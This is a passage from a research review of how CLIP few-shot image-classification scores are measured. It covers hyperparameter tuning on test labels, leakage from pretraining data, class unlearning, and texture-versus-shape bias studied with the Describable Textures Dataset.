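| Zero-shot (no examples) | 82.4% | 89.0% | 43.0% |
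| Nearest class mean (no class names) | 88.0% | 76.8% | 62.4% |
| Blend, λ chosen from the support set | 88.4% | 91.5% | 64.3% |
| Blend, λ chosen using the test labels | 88.8% | 91.7% | 64.9% |
| CLAP | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.0% |
| LP++ | 93.1% | 92.5% | 71.6% |

LP++ gains 28.6 points on DTD but only 3.5 on Pets, partly because zero-shot CLIP misclassifies 57% of DTD images and only 11% of Pets images. The gap is smaller as a share of those errors, since LP++ removes half of them on DTD and about a third on Pets.

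The nearest-class-mean row suggests another reason. On Pets, CLIP scores 76.8% using 16 photographs of each breed and 89.0% using only the breed's name. On DTD, using 16 pictures of each texture scores almost 20 points higher than using the word for it. A breed name refers to one kind of animal, and people often write it beside a photograph. A word like "blotchy" covers many surfaces and overlaps with other words on the list, so pictures help to show how DTD's annotators separated the categories.

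Extra training images also keep improving accuracy for longer on DTD than on Pets. Mrabah and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP ViT-B/32, a version that cuts images into larger patches. On Pets, the first image per class raised accuracy from 85.1% to 89.0%, and the next fifteen added only 2.9 points. On DTD, accuracy rose from 43.0% with no images to 50.0% with one per class, 60.0% with four and 68.7% with 16.

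Ignoring the class names lowers scores substantially when there are very few images. Li and colleagues found that nearest class mean, which ignores the names, scored 40.9% with one image per class, averaged over nine datasets and five models, compared with 64.8% for zero-shot classification. CLAP used the same single image together with the names and reached 69.0%.

### Labels beyond the K examples

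A "one-shot" score should depend on one labelled image per class, but researchers often use more labels to choose settings such as α, β and λ. Li and colleagues point out that the original Tip-Adapter searched for α and β on the test set itself, and that the CoOp protocol includes extra validation images. They also cite Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), who found that leading adaptation methods beat a linear probe only when tuned for each task on a large labelled validation set.

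Li, Su and colleagues (2024) criticise a newer method, DMN, in *Efficient and Context-Aware Label Propagation*. DMN combines the outputs of three classifiers, and they object that it needs a mixing weight for each dataset, which researchers often choose using the test set. The paper's own method uses the same settings for every task.

The extra labels help more when there are fewer training images per class. Li and colleagues measured this for GDA, a method that models each class's image features as a Gaussian distribution and mixes the resulting class scores with CLIP's zero-shot scores. With two images per class, GDA averaged 70.2% when they chose the mixing weight on held-out labels and 64.6% when they chose it from the support set alone. The 5.6-point difference came from labels that a two-shot learner doesn't have. At 16 images per class, the difference was only 0.5 points. Comparisons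 with one or two images per class therefore most need checking, since the main claim there is that a method can learn from little data.

Settings like λ can be chosen without the test labels. For each candidate value of λ, Li and colleagues removed one labelled image at a time from its class average and checked whether the blend still classified it correctly. They kept the value with the most correct answers. This procedure, called leave-one-out, needs at least two labelled images per class but no additional images. On average, its accuracy was 0.8 points below that of the best λ chosen with the test labels.

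### Draws, prompts and missing files

The choice of support images can change a score by several points. In Tonoy and colleagues' held-out test with four images per class, CoOp scored 92.7% on unseen Pets breeds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points over three seeds. The smaller prompt scored 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the runs are treated as independent, the standard error of that 3.7-point difference is about 2.6 points, so this result alone is weak evidence that the smaller prompt is better. The stronger evidence is that, with ViT-B/16, it had the better harmonic mean in all 21 combinations of dataset and number of images.

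With three seeds, a researcher can also choose favourable ones, deliberately or not. Using the same support sets for every method helps, because an unusually easy set then benefits all of them.

Prompts also affect scores. Li and colleagues replaced the generic prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, with wording suited to each dataset, with a set of several prompts, and with descriptions written by a language model. Average zero-shot accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Many published gains are no larger, so a new method tested with better prompts than its rivals may lead only because of the prompts. Better prompts also changed the comparison between methods, with CLAP's lead over the best possible blend shrinking from 2.1 points with the generic prompt to 1.7 with the written descriptions.

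A researcher who wants to repeat a result also needs the list of images in each split. Caltech-101 has no official split, so any "standard" split is just a file that someone made later. If that file is lost, a new random split with the same proportions is a different test. Li and colleagues had a related problem with ImageNet and SUN397. The packaged versions they used contained only evaluation images, so they had to divide those into training and test sets themselves. They also had to rebuild one competing method, HOSO, from its description because no code was public, and its accuracy changed by up to 3.1 points when they changed only the numerical precision of the calculation.

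### Do the gains survive a controlled comparison?

Many few-shot methods contain some version of the blending ratio λ, and the usual argument for it is statistical. The average of a few images is a noisy estimate of a class's true average. The text vector has no such noise, but it lies in the wrong place. If g² is the squared distance from the text vector to the true average, and v is the variance of the image average, the expected squared error of the blend is

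(1 − λ)²g² + λ²v

which is smallest at λ = g² / (g² + v). More images reduce v and move λ towards 1.

Li and colleagues calculated this ratio from the support set and found that it produced a poor classifier. The calculated ratio averaged 0.96, so the class names had almost no weight in the blend, while the most accurate ratio averaged 0.33. Accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average with the calculated ratio than with the best one. On Pets with 16 images, the calculated ratio gave 77.3%, compared with 89.0% for zero-shot CLIP.

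The formula fails partly because it minimises the wrong error. About 78% of the squared distance between text vectors and image averages is a shift that all the classes share. The formula counts this shift as error in the text vectors, even though moving every class vector by the same amount barely changes which class ranks first. Removing the shift recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, so the formula must also fail for other reasons.

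Without any extra labels, CLAP beat blending by 1.9 points on average and LP++ by 1.5, even though the blend's λ was tuned on the test labels. On DTD with 16 images, their leads were 6 to 7 points. On Pets they were less than one point, close to the range of sampling error. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the CoOp splits, CLAP's average lead was 2.3 points, so the result does not depend on their choice of splits.

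This casts doubt on gains of a point or two between blending methods, because choosing λ well without extra labels already recovers most of the possible gain from tuning. It doesn't show that every published blend is inferior, since Li and colleagues built the simple blends themselves. It also doesn't favour every linear probe. Probes designed for few examples clearly did best, but a plain probe on CLIP's features averaged 2.2 points below the test-tuned blend with four or more images per class, and the uncertainty range for that difference included zero.

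To test their view that Adam, not full fine-tuning itself, does the harm when images are few, Mrabah and colleagues trained all of CLIP's weights with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the same learning rate of 0.0001 for both. With ViT-B/32, the average accuracies over three seeds were:

| | Caltech-101 | Pets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 91.4% | 85.1% | 43.0% |
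| Adam, 1 image per class | 30.9% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| SGD, 1 image per class | 93.1% | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| Adam, 16 images per class | 80.1% | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| SGD, 16 images per class | 96.2% | 91.9% | 68.7% |

After training with Adam on one photograph per breed, a model that had recognised 85% of the pets did little better than guessing. The two algorithms take steps of very different sizes. SGD changes each weight by the learning rate η times its gradient g, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam also divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. On the first step, that average contains only the current gradient, so the change is

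−η × g / (|g| + ε) ≈ −η × sign(g)

where ε is a tiny constant. Almost every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is very small. Mrabah and colleagues measured Adam's first update as 213 times the size of SGD's on Pets and 126 times on DTD. When they lowered Adam's learning rate so that the first updates matched, its average accuracy across six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above the 74.9% of SGD.

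Mrabah and colleagues mainly blame statistics estimated from too few images, but their measurements suggest that the learning rate mattered more. Estimating those statistics from the support set instead of the full training set made Adam's updates about three times too large, which explains only a small part of a 126-fold or 213-fold difference. On DTD, they tried learning rates as low as 0.00001 and Adam still trailed SGD, but matching SGD's first update would have required a rate of about 0.0000008. The experiment refutes the claim that full fine-tuning must fail with few images, but it doesn't show that SGD is better than well-tuned Adam.

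Mrabah and colleagues' claim that full fine-tuning beats lighter methods needs the same caution. They fixed each method's settings across all datasets, which avoids tuning on extra labels, but CoOp and LoRA also used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and might have done better with a different rate. Results from another paper give the claim some support. Tonoy and colleagues ran CoOp on ViT-B/16 with 16 images per class and got 95.5% on Caltech-101, 92.3% on Pets and 69.1% on DTD. Mrabah and colleagues' full fine-tuning of the same model reached 95.7%, 93.3% and 68.1% with only eight images per class.

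## Do few-shot scores show learning, or knowledge from pretraining?

With 16 labelled images per class, the best methods in Li and colleagues' comparison raised CLIP's accuracy by at least 28 points on DTD but by less than 4 on Pets. Most of the few-shot score on Pets therefore comes from pretraining.

How much this matters depends on what the pretraining data contained. If it contained the test photographs, the model may have memorised the answers. If it contained other photographs of beagles, recognising a new one is a real skill, but the model did not learn the breed from one labelled example. If it contained only the word "beagle", the model has to learn what the breed looks like from the labelled examples.

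### Copies of the test images

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's 400 million training images for copies of test images from 35 datasets. They ran a duplicate detector, inspected the closest matches by hand, and set a similarity threshold for each dataset. Test images above the threshold formed an "Overlap" set and the rest a "Clean" set. The inflation of a score is the accuracy on all images minus the accuracy on the Clean set. If a share s of the test images overlaps, this equals

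inflation = s × (accuracy on Overlap − accuracy on Clean)

The median share was 2.2%, which is too small to inflate scores much. For a model that gets 90% of clean images right, a perfect score on the copies would add only 0.022 × 10, or 0.22 percentage points.

The measured effects were small too. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, and accuracy moved by more than 0.1 points on only seven. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird species with 12.1% overlap. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, had 21.5% overlap but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of the copied photographs often did not mention the place, so memorising the captions would not have helped.

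*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) applies this audit to 12 few-shot benchmarks and lists DTD among those without overlap. It found no noticeable difference in performance between benchmarks with and without possible overlap.

Radford and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the audit. They could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. The Overlap and Clean sets may also differ in difficulty. On Kinetics-700, a video dataset, many of the images flagged as copies were black frames between scenes, and accuracy was about 20% lower on the Overlap set. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* calls the analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that both sets come from the same distribution.

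Audits of other models also found small effects. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports removing fewer than 50,000 near-duplicates of test images from a collection of about 300 million pictures. Accuracy barely changed in a separate check that removed the duplicates from the test sets instead. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) reports 15 copies among 25,417 test images for a newer image-and-text model, and removing them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points. Those test sets measure how well a model matches images with captions, so the result is only indirect evidence about Caltech-101, Pets and DTD. Still, copied test images are unlikely to explain much of CLIP's accuracy.

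### Other pictures of the same class

A model pretrained on ImageNet has already trained on labelled photographs of many of the breeds in Pets. Of the 25 dog breeds, 21 match an ImageNet class by name, all except the American bulldog, American pit bull terrier, Havanese and Shiba Inu. Of the 12 cat breeds, ImageNet has classes for the Persian and Siamese, and an "Egyptian cat" class that roughly matches the Egyptian Mau, but none for the other nine. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so a model given one labelled beagle in a "one-shot" test has already trained on about 1,280 others.

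CLIP trained on image-text pairs rather than a fixed list of classes. Radford and colleagues collected the pairs with 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 for each term. The terms included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of its more popular articles, and the entries of WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its class names. They probably also included most breed names and many of DTD's words, though a picture whose caption contains "dotted" need not be a close-up of dots.

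Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how closely a model's accuracy on a concept follows how often that concept appears in the pretraining data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including the class names of Caltech-101, Pets and DTD. For each concept, they counted the pretraining images whose captions named it and in which an image-tagging program detected it. They compared these counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

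Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10 points and a class with 1,000 examples scores 40%. Reaching 50% would take 10,000 examples and reaching 60% would take 100,000, so each further 10-point gain requires ten times as much data. The main results are averages over 17 classification datasets, so the slope for Pets or DTD alone could be different.

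The trend might arise because common concepts also have more near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a 200-million-pair collection from which they had removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell substantially, though part of the fall may come from having a quarter less data, and the relationship with frequency remained. Removing only exact copies barely affects a score.

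They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. At the same time, Parashar and colleagues studied another web collection and also found that CLIP does worse on rare concepts.

This evidence is correlational, and rare classes may be harder for other reasons. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks much like several other birds, while a common object may have no close lookalike. The trend does show that the classes in a "zero-shot" test often appeared in the model's pretraining data. It doesn't show that CLIP has merely memorised common classes, because most of the test photographs were not in that data.

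Exposure to the name alone is harder to isolate. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, no concept appeared in both the picture and the caption. A name's frequency in text can therefore overstate how often the training images showed what it refers to. The closest natural test is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar pictures in CLIP's training data, although the names of digits are common words and printed digits are common in images. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, far above the 10% expected from guessing but below a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels.

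### Removing a dataset's classes from CLIP

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, tried to test few-shot learning without this prior exposure. They argue that the usual tests are "partially transductive", meaning that the model has probably already seen the classes it is supposed to learn. Because retraining CLIP without those classes would be too expensive and its training data is not public, they used unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model.

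Their technique, Selective Synaptic Dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the classes to be forgotten than for other classes. A weight's importance F is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to it, which measures how strongly small changes in the weight affect the model's errors. The researchers calculate F once on the dataset to be forgotten and once on several datasets to be retained. If F_forget is more than α times F_retain, they multiply the weight by

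β = min(λ × F_retain / F_forget, 1)

and otherwise leave it alone. The settings α and λ control how many weights shrink and by how much. For example, take α = 5 and λ = 1, and a weight with an importance of 20 for the forgotten classes and 2 for the others. Since 20 is more than 5 × 2, the weight shrinks to a tenth of its size.

They applied this separately to seven datasets, including Caltech-101 and Stanford Dogs, which contains images of dog breeds. They did not include Pets, and they used DTD only to check that unlearning had left unrelated knowledge intact. After each round of unlearning, they ran 13 existing few-shot methods and their own new method, SEPRES, with 1 to 16 images per class and three random seeds.

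Average zero-shot accuracy fell from 62.3% to 3.5%, and for most methods the labelled images restored little of it. CoOp's average accuracy over all datasets and numbers of labelled images dropped from 71.4% to 15.3%. SEPRES fell much less, from 75.4% to 56.4%. Kravets and colleagues report an average loss of 55% for the 13 existing methods, but their published averages for each method give about 58 points.

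On Caltech-101, zero-shot accuracy went from 93.3% to 8.0%. The table shows what some of the methods achieved with labelled images.

| Method | Original CLIP, 1 per class | Original CLIP, 16 per class | After unlearning, 1 per class | After unlearning, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 92.4% | 95.5% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| CLIP-LoRA | 94.0% | 96.0% | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| PromptSRC | 92.9% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 18.2% |
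| TaskRes | 92.8% | 94.7% | 13.9% | 59.8% |
| SEPRES | 93.5% | 96.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% |

Kravets and colleagues conclude that the usual high scores depend on CLIP's knowledge of the classes from pretraining, and that most methods cannot teach it new classes. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on whether the altered CLIP resembles a model that never saw the classes.

### Did unlearning remove the right knowledge?

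General damage seems limited. Kravets and colleagues tested each altered model on five datasets not used for forgetting or retaining, and average accuracy fell by only about 0.6 to 3.2 points. But this check can miss damage to features that the forgotten classes share with similar classes. For example, a model that never saw a dog could still learn about fur from pictures of bears. If fur matters little for classifying the retained datasets, the damping rule may remove the model's knowledge of fur along with its knowledge of dogs.

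SEPRES reached 94.8% on Caltech-101 using the same altered CLIP with which CoOp reached only 17.3%, which suggests that a lot of useful visual information survived the alteration. Sixteen pictures per class are far too few to build a vision model, so the image network must still have been producing features that SEPRES could use to separate the classes. Most methods lacked a way to connect those features to the class labels.

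SEPRES has a route that CoOp lacks. CoOp's learned prompt still has to pass through the altered text network. SEPRES also learns prompts inside both networks and adds a freely adjustable vector to each class's final text vector:

class vector = text network's output + α × learned vector

(This α is a scaling constant, unrelated to the one in the damping rule.) Even if the text network produces useless output for "anchor", the learned vector can move the class to the right place. TaskRes adjusts the final text vectors in a similar way, and it was the only existing method to recover substantially on Caltech-101. But it averaged just 9.4% over the seven datasets, so adjustable class vectors are not a full explanation. TaskRes was also among the weakest methods on the original CLIP, possibly because its settings let the vectors move too little.

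The scores of the other methods also point to the text network. CoOp, CLIP-LoRA and PromptSRC work quite differently, but with 16 images per class, all three scored between 17.3% and 18.2% on Caltech-101 and between 48.0% and 50.0% on Oxford Flowers. If they had merely been slow to relearn the classes, their scores would probably have varied more, so they may have run into a common limit.

The damping formula suggests what that limit could be. CLIP's text network stores a vector for each word or piece of a word. If a word occurs only in the names of the forgotten classes, its vector has no importance for the retained data, so F_retain and β are both zero and the rule erases the vector completely. Two class names made of erased words, with the same number of pieces, would give the text network identical inputs, so no shared prompt could separate them, however many pictures it was trained on.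 Kravets and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits their results on aircraft models. Aircraft names contain many numbers, as do the car names in the retained data, so more of their word vectors should survive. CLIP-LoRA reached 46.1% on aircraft after unlearning, close to SEPRES's 48.0%.

Another of their experiments shows that low zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model can fail to match pictures with names while its image features remain intact. They tried an alternative technique that changes only the final projection of the text network and leaves the image network untouched. Average accuracy on dogs, cars and flowers still fell to 4.3%.

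When Kravets and colleagues strengthened the unlearning until CLIP lost 25% of its general knowledge, the average accuracy of TaskRes rose from 9.4% to 12.6%, while CoOp's fell from 15.4% to 8.0%. Less knowledge should not help a method learn, so a score after unlearning seems to depend partly on how well the method works with a model damaged in that particular way.

### The check against models trained from scratch

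Kravets and colleagues compared unlearning a group of classes with never training on it, using smaller CLIP-style models trained on ImageNet. For each of three groups (dogs, birds and vehicles), they trained one model without the group and another on everything, then made the second model unlearn the group. If unlearning works as intended, few-shot methods should do equally well on both models.

The 13 existing methods had similar average accuracy on both models, about 6.7% when the model had never seen the classes and 7.0% when it had unlearned them. But this similarity is weak evidence that the two models have the same knowledge, because both scores are very low, and methods that fail on both models will get similar scores whatever the models contain.

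SEPRES, which can make better use of what remains, did not give equal results:

| SEPRES accuracy | Classes never seen | Classes unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1 to 16 images per class | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| 16 images per class | 24.0% | 41.8% |
| Birds only, 16 images per class | 28.6% | 56.4% |

The unlearned models still contained something that helped with the forgotten classes and nearly doubled accuracy on birds. Part of the gap may come from better general features, since the models trained without a group were also slightly worse on the remaining classes (48% to 53%, compared with 55% to 56%). Even so, the recovery of SEPRES on the original CLIP cannot count as pure learning of new classes, because some of it is probably the recovery of old knowledge.

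The from-scratch models also differ from CLIP in their exposure to words. They trained on ImageNet pictures with captions built from class names, so leaving out the dogs also removed the dogs' names. A full-size CLIP trained without dog pictures could still learn from text how "beagle" relates to other words. The low scores in this check are therefore a poor estimate of how CLIP would handle a class that appears in its training text but not in its training pictures.

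The experiments show that most CLIP few-shot methods fail when the link between class names and images breaks. They do not show that CoOp would score 15% on classes that are truly new. Training a linear probe, which needs no class names, on the altered image features would help show whether unlearning mainly broke the link to the names (a high score) or also damaged the image features (a low score).

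### When prior knowledge should count

Pretraining is meant to give a model knowledge it can reuse, so removing that knowledge before a test may seem unreasonable. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* goes further and argues that even having the same image appear in both pretraining and use can be fairly realistic, because these models train on so much of the internet.

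People rely on prior knowledge too. Radford and colleagues tested five people on Pets, who averaged 53.7% with no example photographs and 75.7% with one per breed. A second example did not raise the average. Most of the gain from the first example came on images that participants had been very unsure about, which suggests that one photograph was enough for them to match a breed name they partly knew to an animal.

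CLIP scored 93.5% on the same test without any examples, but it used new examples less well. On average over 20 datasets, its zero-shot classifier matched a linear probe trained on four images per class, so a probe trained on one image per class did worse than the zero-shot classifier, which used only the class names. When Radford and colleagues tried keeping the probe's weights close to the zero-shot weights, tuning often made this constraint so strong that the resulting few-shot classifier was simply the zero-shot one.

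The ordinary score is the right one for someone who wants an app to sort photographs of common dog breeds, because it does not matter to them whether the model learned about beagles from the web or from the 16 photographs supplied. The ordinary score is also right for choosing between pretrained models for a task with familiar classes, provided that copied test images have not inflated the scores.

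The ordinary score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle new classes. Kravets and colleagues mention emerging diseases and new types of harmful AI-generated content, which may have had no pictures or settled names on the web when the model was trained. The score also doesn't reliably show that one method learns better from examples than another, since a method can score well by leaving CLIP's existing answers unchanged. Reporting zero-shot accuracy beside the few-shot result at least shows how much the examples improved accuracy.

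Unlearning a class can imitate a new one, but using a class that appeared after pretraining would avoid doubts about what the model forgot. Radford and colleagues could rule out overlap between CLIP's training data and two of their datasets because the images in those datasets were newer. Caltech-101, Pets and DTD all appeared years before CLIP, so overlap can't be ruled out in the same way for them.

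## What can the Describable Textures Dataset show about texture and robustness?

A high score on DTD shows that a model can name surface patterns, but not whether it relies on them to recognise objects, because none of its 47 labels is an object category. Researchers have studied that reliance with other images, mostly from ImageNet. They use DTD as a sample of what people call textures and as a source of images that a model trained on ImageNet should reject as unfamiliar.

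### Naming a texture and depending on it

Cimpoi and colleagues chose pictures that a texture fills almost completely, so that a program could describe the pattern without first finding it in a larger scene. DTD images therefore rarely show the outline of a whole object. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the outline and the fur, so one can't tell from a model's answer which of them it used.

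A linear probe learns its own weights for a model's features, so it can succeed on DTD with information that the model doesn't use to recognise objects. Suppose two networks both have features that encode whether a surface is striped, but network A identifies zebras mainly by their stripes and network B by the shape of the head. A probe trained on DTD could reach the same accuracy on both, even though smoothing away the stripes would stop only network A from recognising zebras.

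A poor DTD score doesn't show that a model ignores texture either, because a network could depend heavily on fur to recognise cats and still have no features that separate "bumpy" from "pitted". Similarly, earlier studies cited by Burgert and colleagues found that the deeper layers of a network encode shape even though the classifier doesn't use it consistently.

DTD's definition of texture also overlaps with what other researchers call shape. Cimpoi and colleagues were surprised to find that a method designed for recognising objects beat specialised texture programs on DTD. The method starts from SIFT descriptors, which record the directions of edges in small patches of a picture. Edges matter for many of DTD's words, such as "chequered", "spiralled" and "cobwebbed". These words describe arrangements of lines, which a researcher studying objects might well call local shape.

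### Pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks for texture bias using mixed pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the pictures with neural style transfer, which adjusts an image step by step so that a network's features keep the layout they have for one picture (the cat) and the correlations between features match those for another (the elephant skin).

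The usual measure counts only the answers that match one of the two classes:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 mixed pictures and gives the shape class 200 times, the texture class 600 times and another class 200 times. Its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%, although it named the shape correctly in only 20% of the pictures. Shape bias measures the network's preference between the two cues but not how well it uses either one.

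Geirhos and colleagues built a training set called Stylized-ImageNet to weaken texture as a cue. They repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and kept the original labels. One cat might have the brushstrokes of a landscape and the next those of a portrait, so the outline still helps a network predict "cat" but the brushstrokes don't. Training on these images made ResNet-50 follow shape in most of its decisions. Since the network's design stayed the same, its texture bias must depend at least partly on the pictures it learns from.

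The retrained network was also more robust to most image distortions, but this may be because repainting made the training pictures more varied, rather than because the network relied more on shape. Burgert and colleagues cite Mummadi and colleagues (2021) for evidence that training on stylised images may improve robustness independently of shape bias. They also cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises.

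### Objections to the mixed pictures

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the way Geirhos and colleagues built and ran the test.

They argue that the "texture" in a mixed picture also includes colours and pieces of outline, which style transfer carries over. In one picture, chairs supply the texture for the shape of a boat, and some of the chairs' contours come with it. A network that classifies the picture as a chair may have recognised those contours.

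Another objection is that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all parts of an image. If the boat takes up a third of the picture, the shape evidence comes only from that third, so the network may follow texture because there is more of it.

The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each class as a silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to outlines, especially when they were unsure. This could have inflated the human preference for shape, but it can't explain why the networks preferred texture.

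Burgert and colleagues also question whether a preference for texture shows that a network depends on it. A network may follow texture when cues conflict because texture is more prominent, yet lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs without fine texture. They therefore measure texture reliance as the drop in accuracy when fine surface detail is removed.

### Removing one cue at a time

To remove texture, Burgert and colleagues used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour q in the average for pixel p is

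w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) × exp(−‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / 2σ_c²)

where I(p) is the colour at p, and σₛ and σ_c set how quickly the weight falls with distance and with difference in colour. At their setting of σ_c = 170, a neighbour whose colour differs by 34 units has a colour weight of 0.98, and one that differs by 340 has a weight of 0.14. The filter therefore averages away the grain within a surface but mostly keeps the edge between a dark cat and a white wall.

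To remove shape, they cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, which breaks up the outline but can keep an eye or a wheel intact. A 6 × 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide and breaks up many of these parts too. To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

They tested people and networks on the same 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 broad categories such as aeroplanes and knives. Twenty participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and picked a category from an alphabetical list of written names, which avoids the problem with the silhouette icons. Each participant saw only one version of any picture, so nobody could recognise a scrambled photograph from having seen the original.

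The table gives accuracy on altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
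| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but only 28% when the image was cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. The shuffled pieces contain all the original fine detail, so a network that needed only texture should have done well on them. This is the best evidence in the study against the idea that ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture alone. The large drop in accuracy between 9 and 36 pieces suggests that the network depends on parts of intermediate size, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

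The smoothing result is weaker evidence because the filter left much of the texture in place. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture (fine detail) and shape (edge structure) survived each alteration, with the original picture scoring 1 on both. The bilateral filter lowered the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. Cutting the picture into 36 pieces and shuffling them left the texture score at 1.00 but lowered the shape score to 0.18. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but shuffling seems to have removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. That difference probably explains part of the contrast between 28% and 80%.

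The table also shows that ResNet-50 depends on texture more than people do. Smoothing reduced the network's accuracy by about 20% and people's by 2%. The network can therefore rely less on texture than on local shape and still rely on texture much more than people do. On this reading, Geirhos and colleagues were right that people and networks differ, even if "biased towards texture" is a poor description of what the network mainly uses.

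The choice of photographs could also have made the networks look less dependent on any one cue. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures may contain several strong cues, so that losing one reduces accuracy only slightly. The networks might lose more accuracy on harder photographs.

Training made a large difference. With a modern recipe, which alters the training images in more varied ways and trains for longer, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces and shuffled. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. But some modern recipes include Cutout, which blanks out squares of the training images, and Burgert and colleagues concede that training on such images may help a network recognise shuffled ones. A smaller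 drop in accuracy may therefore reflect familiarity with damaged images as well as better use of shape.

They concede other limits too. Shape, texture and colour depend on one another, and no filter can completely remove one without affecting the others. Shuffling also creates straight edges that were not in the photograph, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape. The human test used brief glimpses and only 16 categories, so it doesn't capture how people see in everyday life.

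### Caltech-101, Pets and the missing test on DTD

Burgert and colleagues then fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on several datasets, including Caltech-101 and Pets. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and accuracy on the original pictures scores 1:

retained accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on original images − chance)

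For example, if a Pets model falls from 90% to 86% and guessing gives 2.7%, it retains 83.3/87.3, or 95.4%.

Smoothing had little effect on either dataset, greyscale had a minor one, and shuffling reduced performance the most. The small effect of smoothing on Pets is a little surprising, since the dataset's creators got their best result by adding a description of the fur to one of the face. The fine-tuned network may rely on the shape of ears and muzzles. It may also use large coat markings, which an edge-preserving filter would leave visible. In further tests that suppressed two cues at once, networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

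DTD was not among the datasets tested, and the results on objects don't carry over to it. Remote sensing is a closer comparison. Networks trained to classify aerial and satellite pictures lost much more accuracy from smoothing than networks trained on objects did. Burgert and colleagues suggest this is because many land-use classes, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures. A network trained on DTD would presumably be at least as sensitive to smoothing for some of the dataset's texture words.

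Even so, the results of removing "texture" from DTD would be hard to interpret. Burgert and colleagues use the word for repeated patterns and fine surface detail, but their filter acts mainly on the fine detail. A chequered tablecloth with large squares would probably still look chequered after smoothing, while a "freckled" or "porous" surface could lose the feature its label describes. A drop in accuracy would then reflect both the model's reliance on fine detail and labels that no longer fit their pictures.

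### Do networks group textures as people do?

A study that does use DTD compares the pictures that a network treats as similar with the groups that people made. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues tested 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They ran all 5,640 DTD pictures through each network and described every picture by its Gram matrix, which records how strongly pairs of features occur together:

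Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

Here Fᵢₘ is the response of feature i at position m. If feature i detects vertical edges and feature j detects red, Gᵢⱼ is large when red and vertical edges appear in the same places. The sum runs over the whole picture, so the matrix doesn't encode where those places are. Style transfer uses the same kind of correlations, so the study is also relevant to the mixed pictures.

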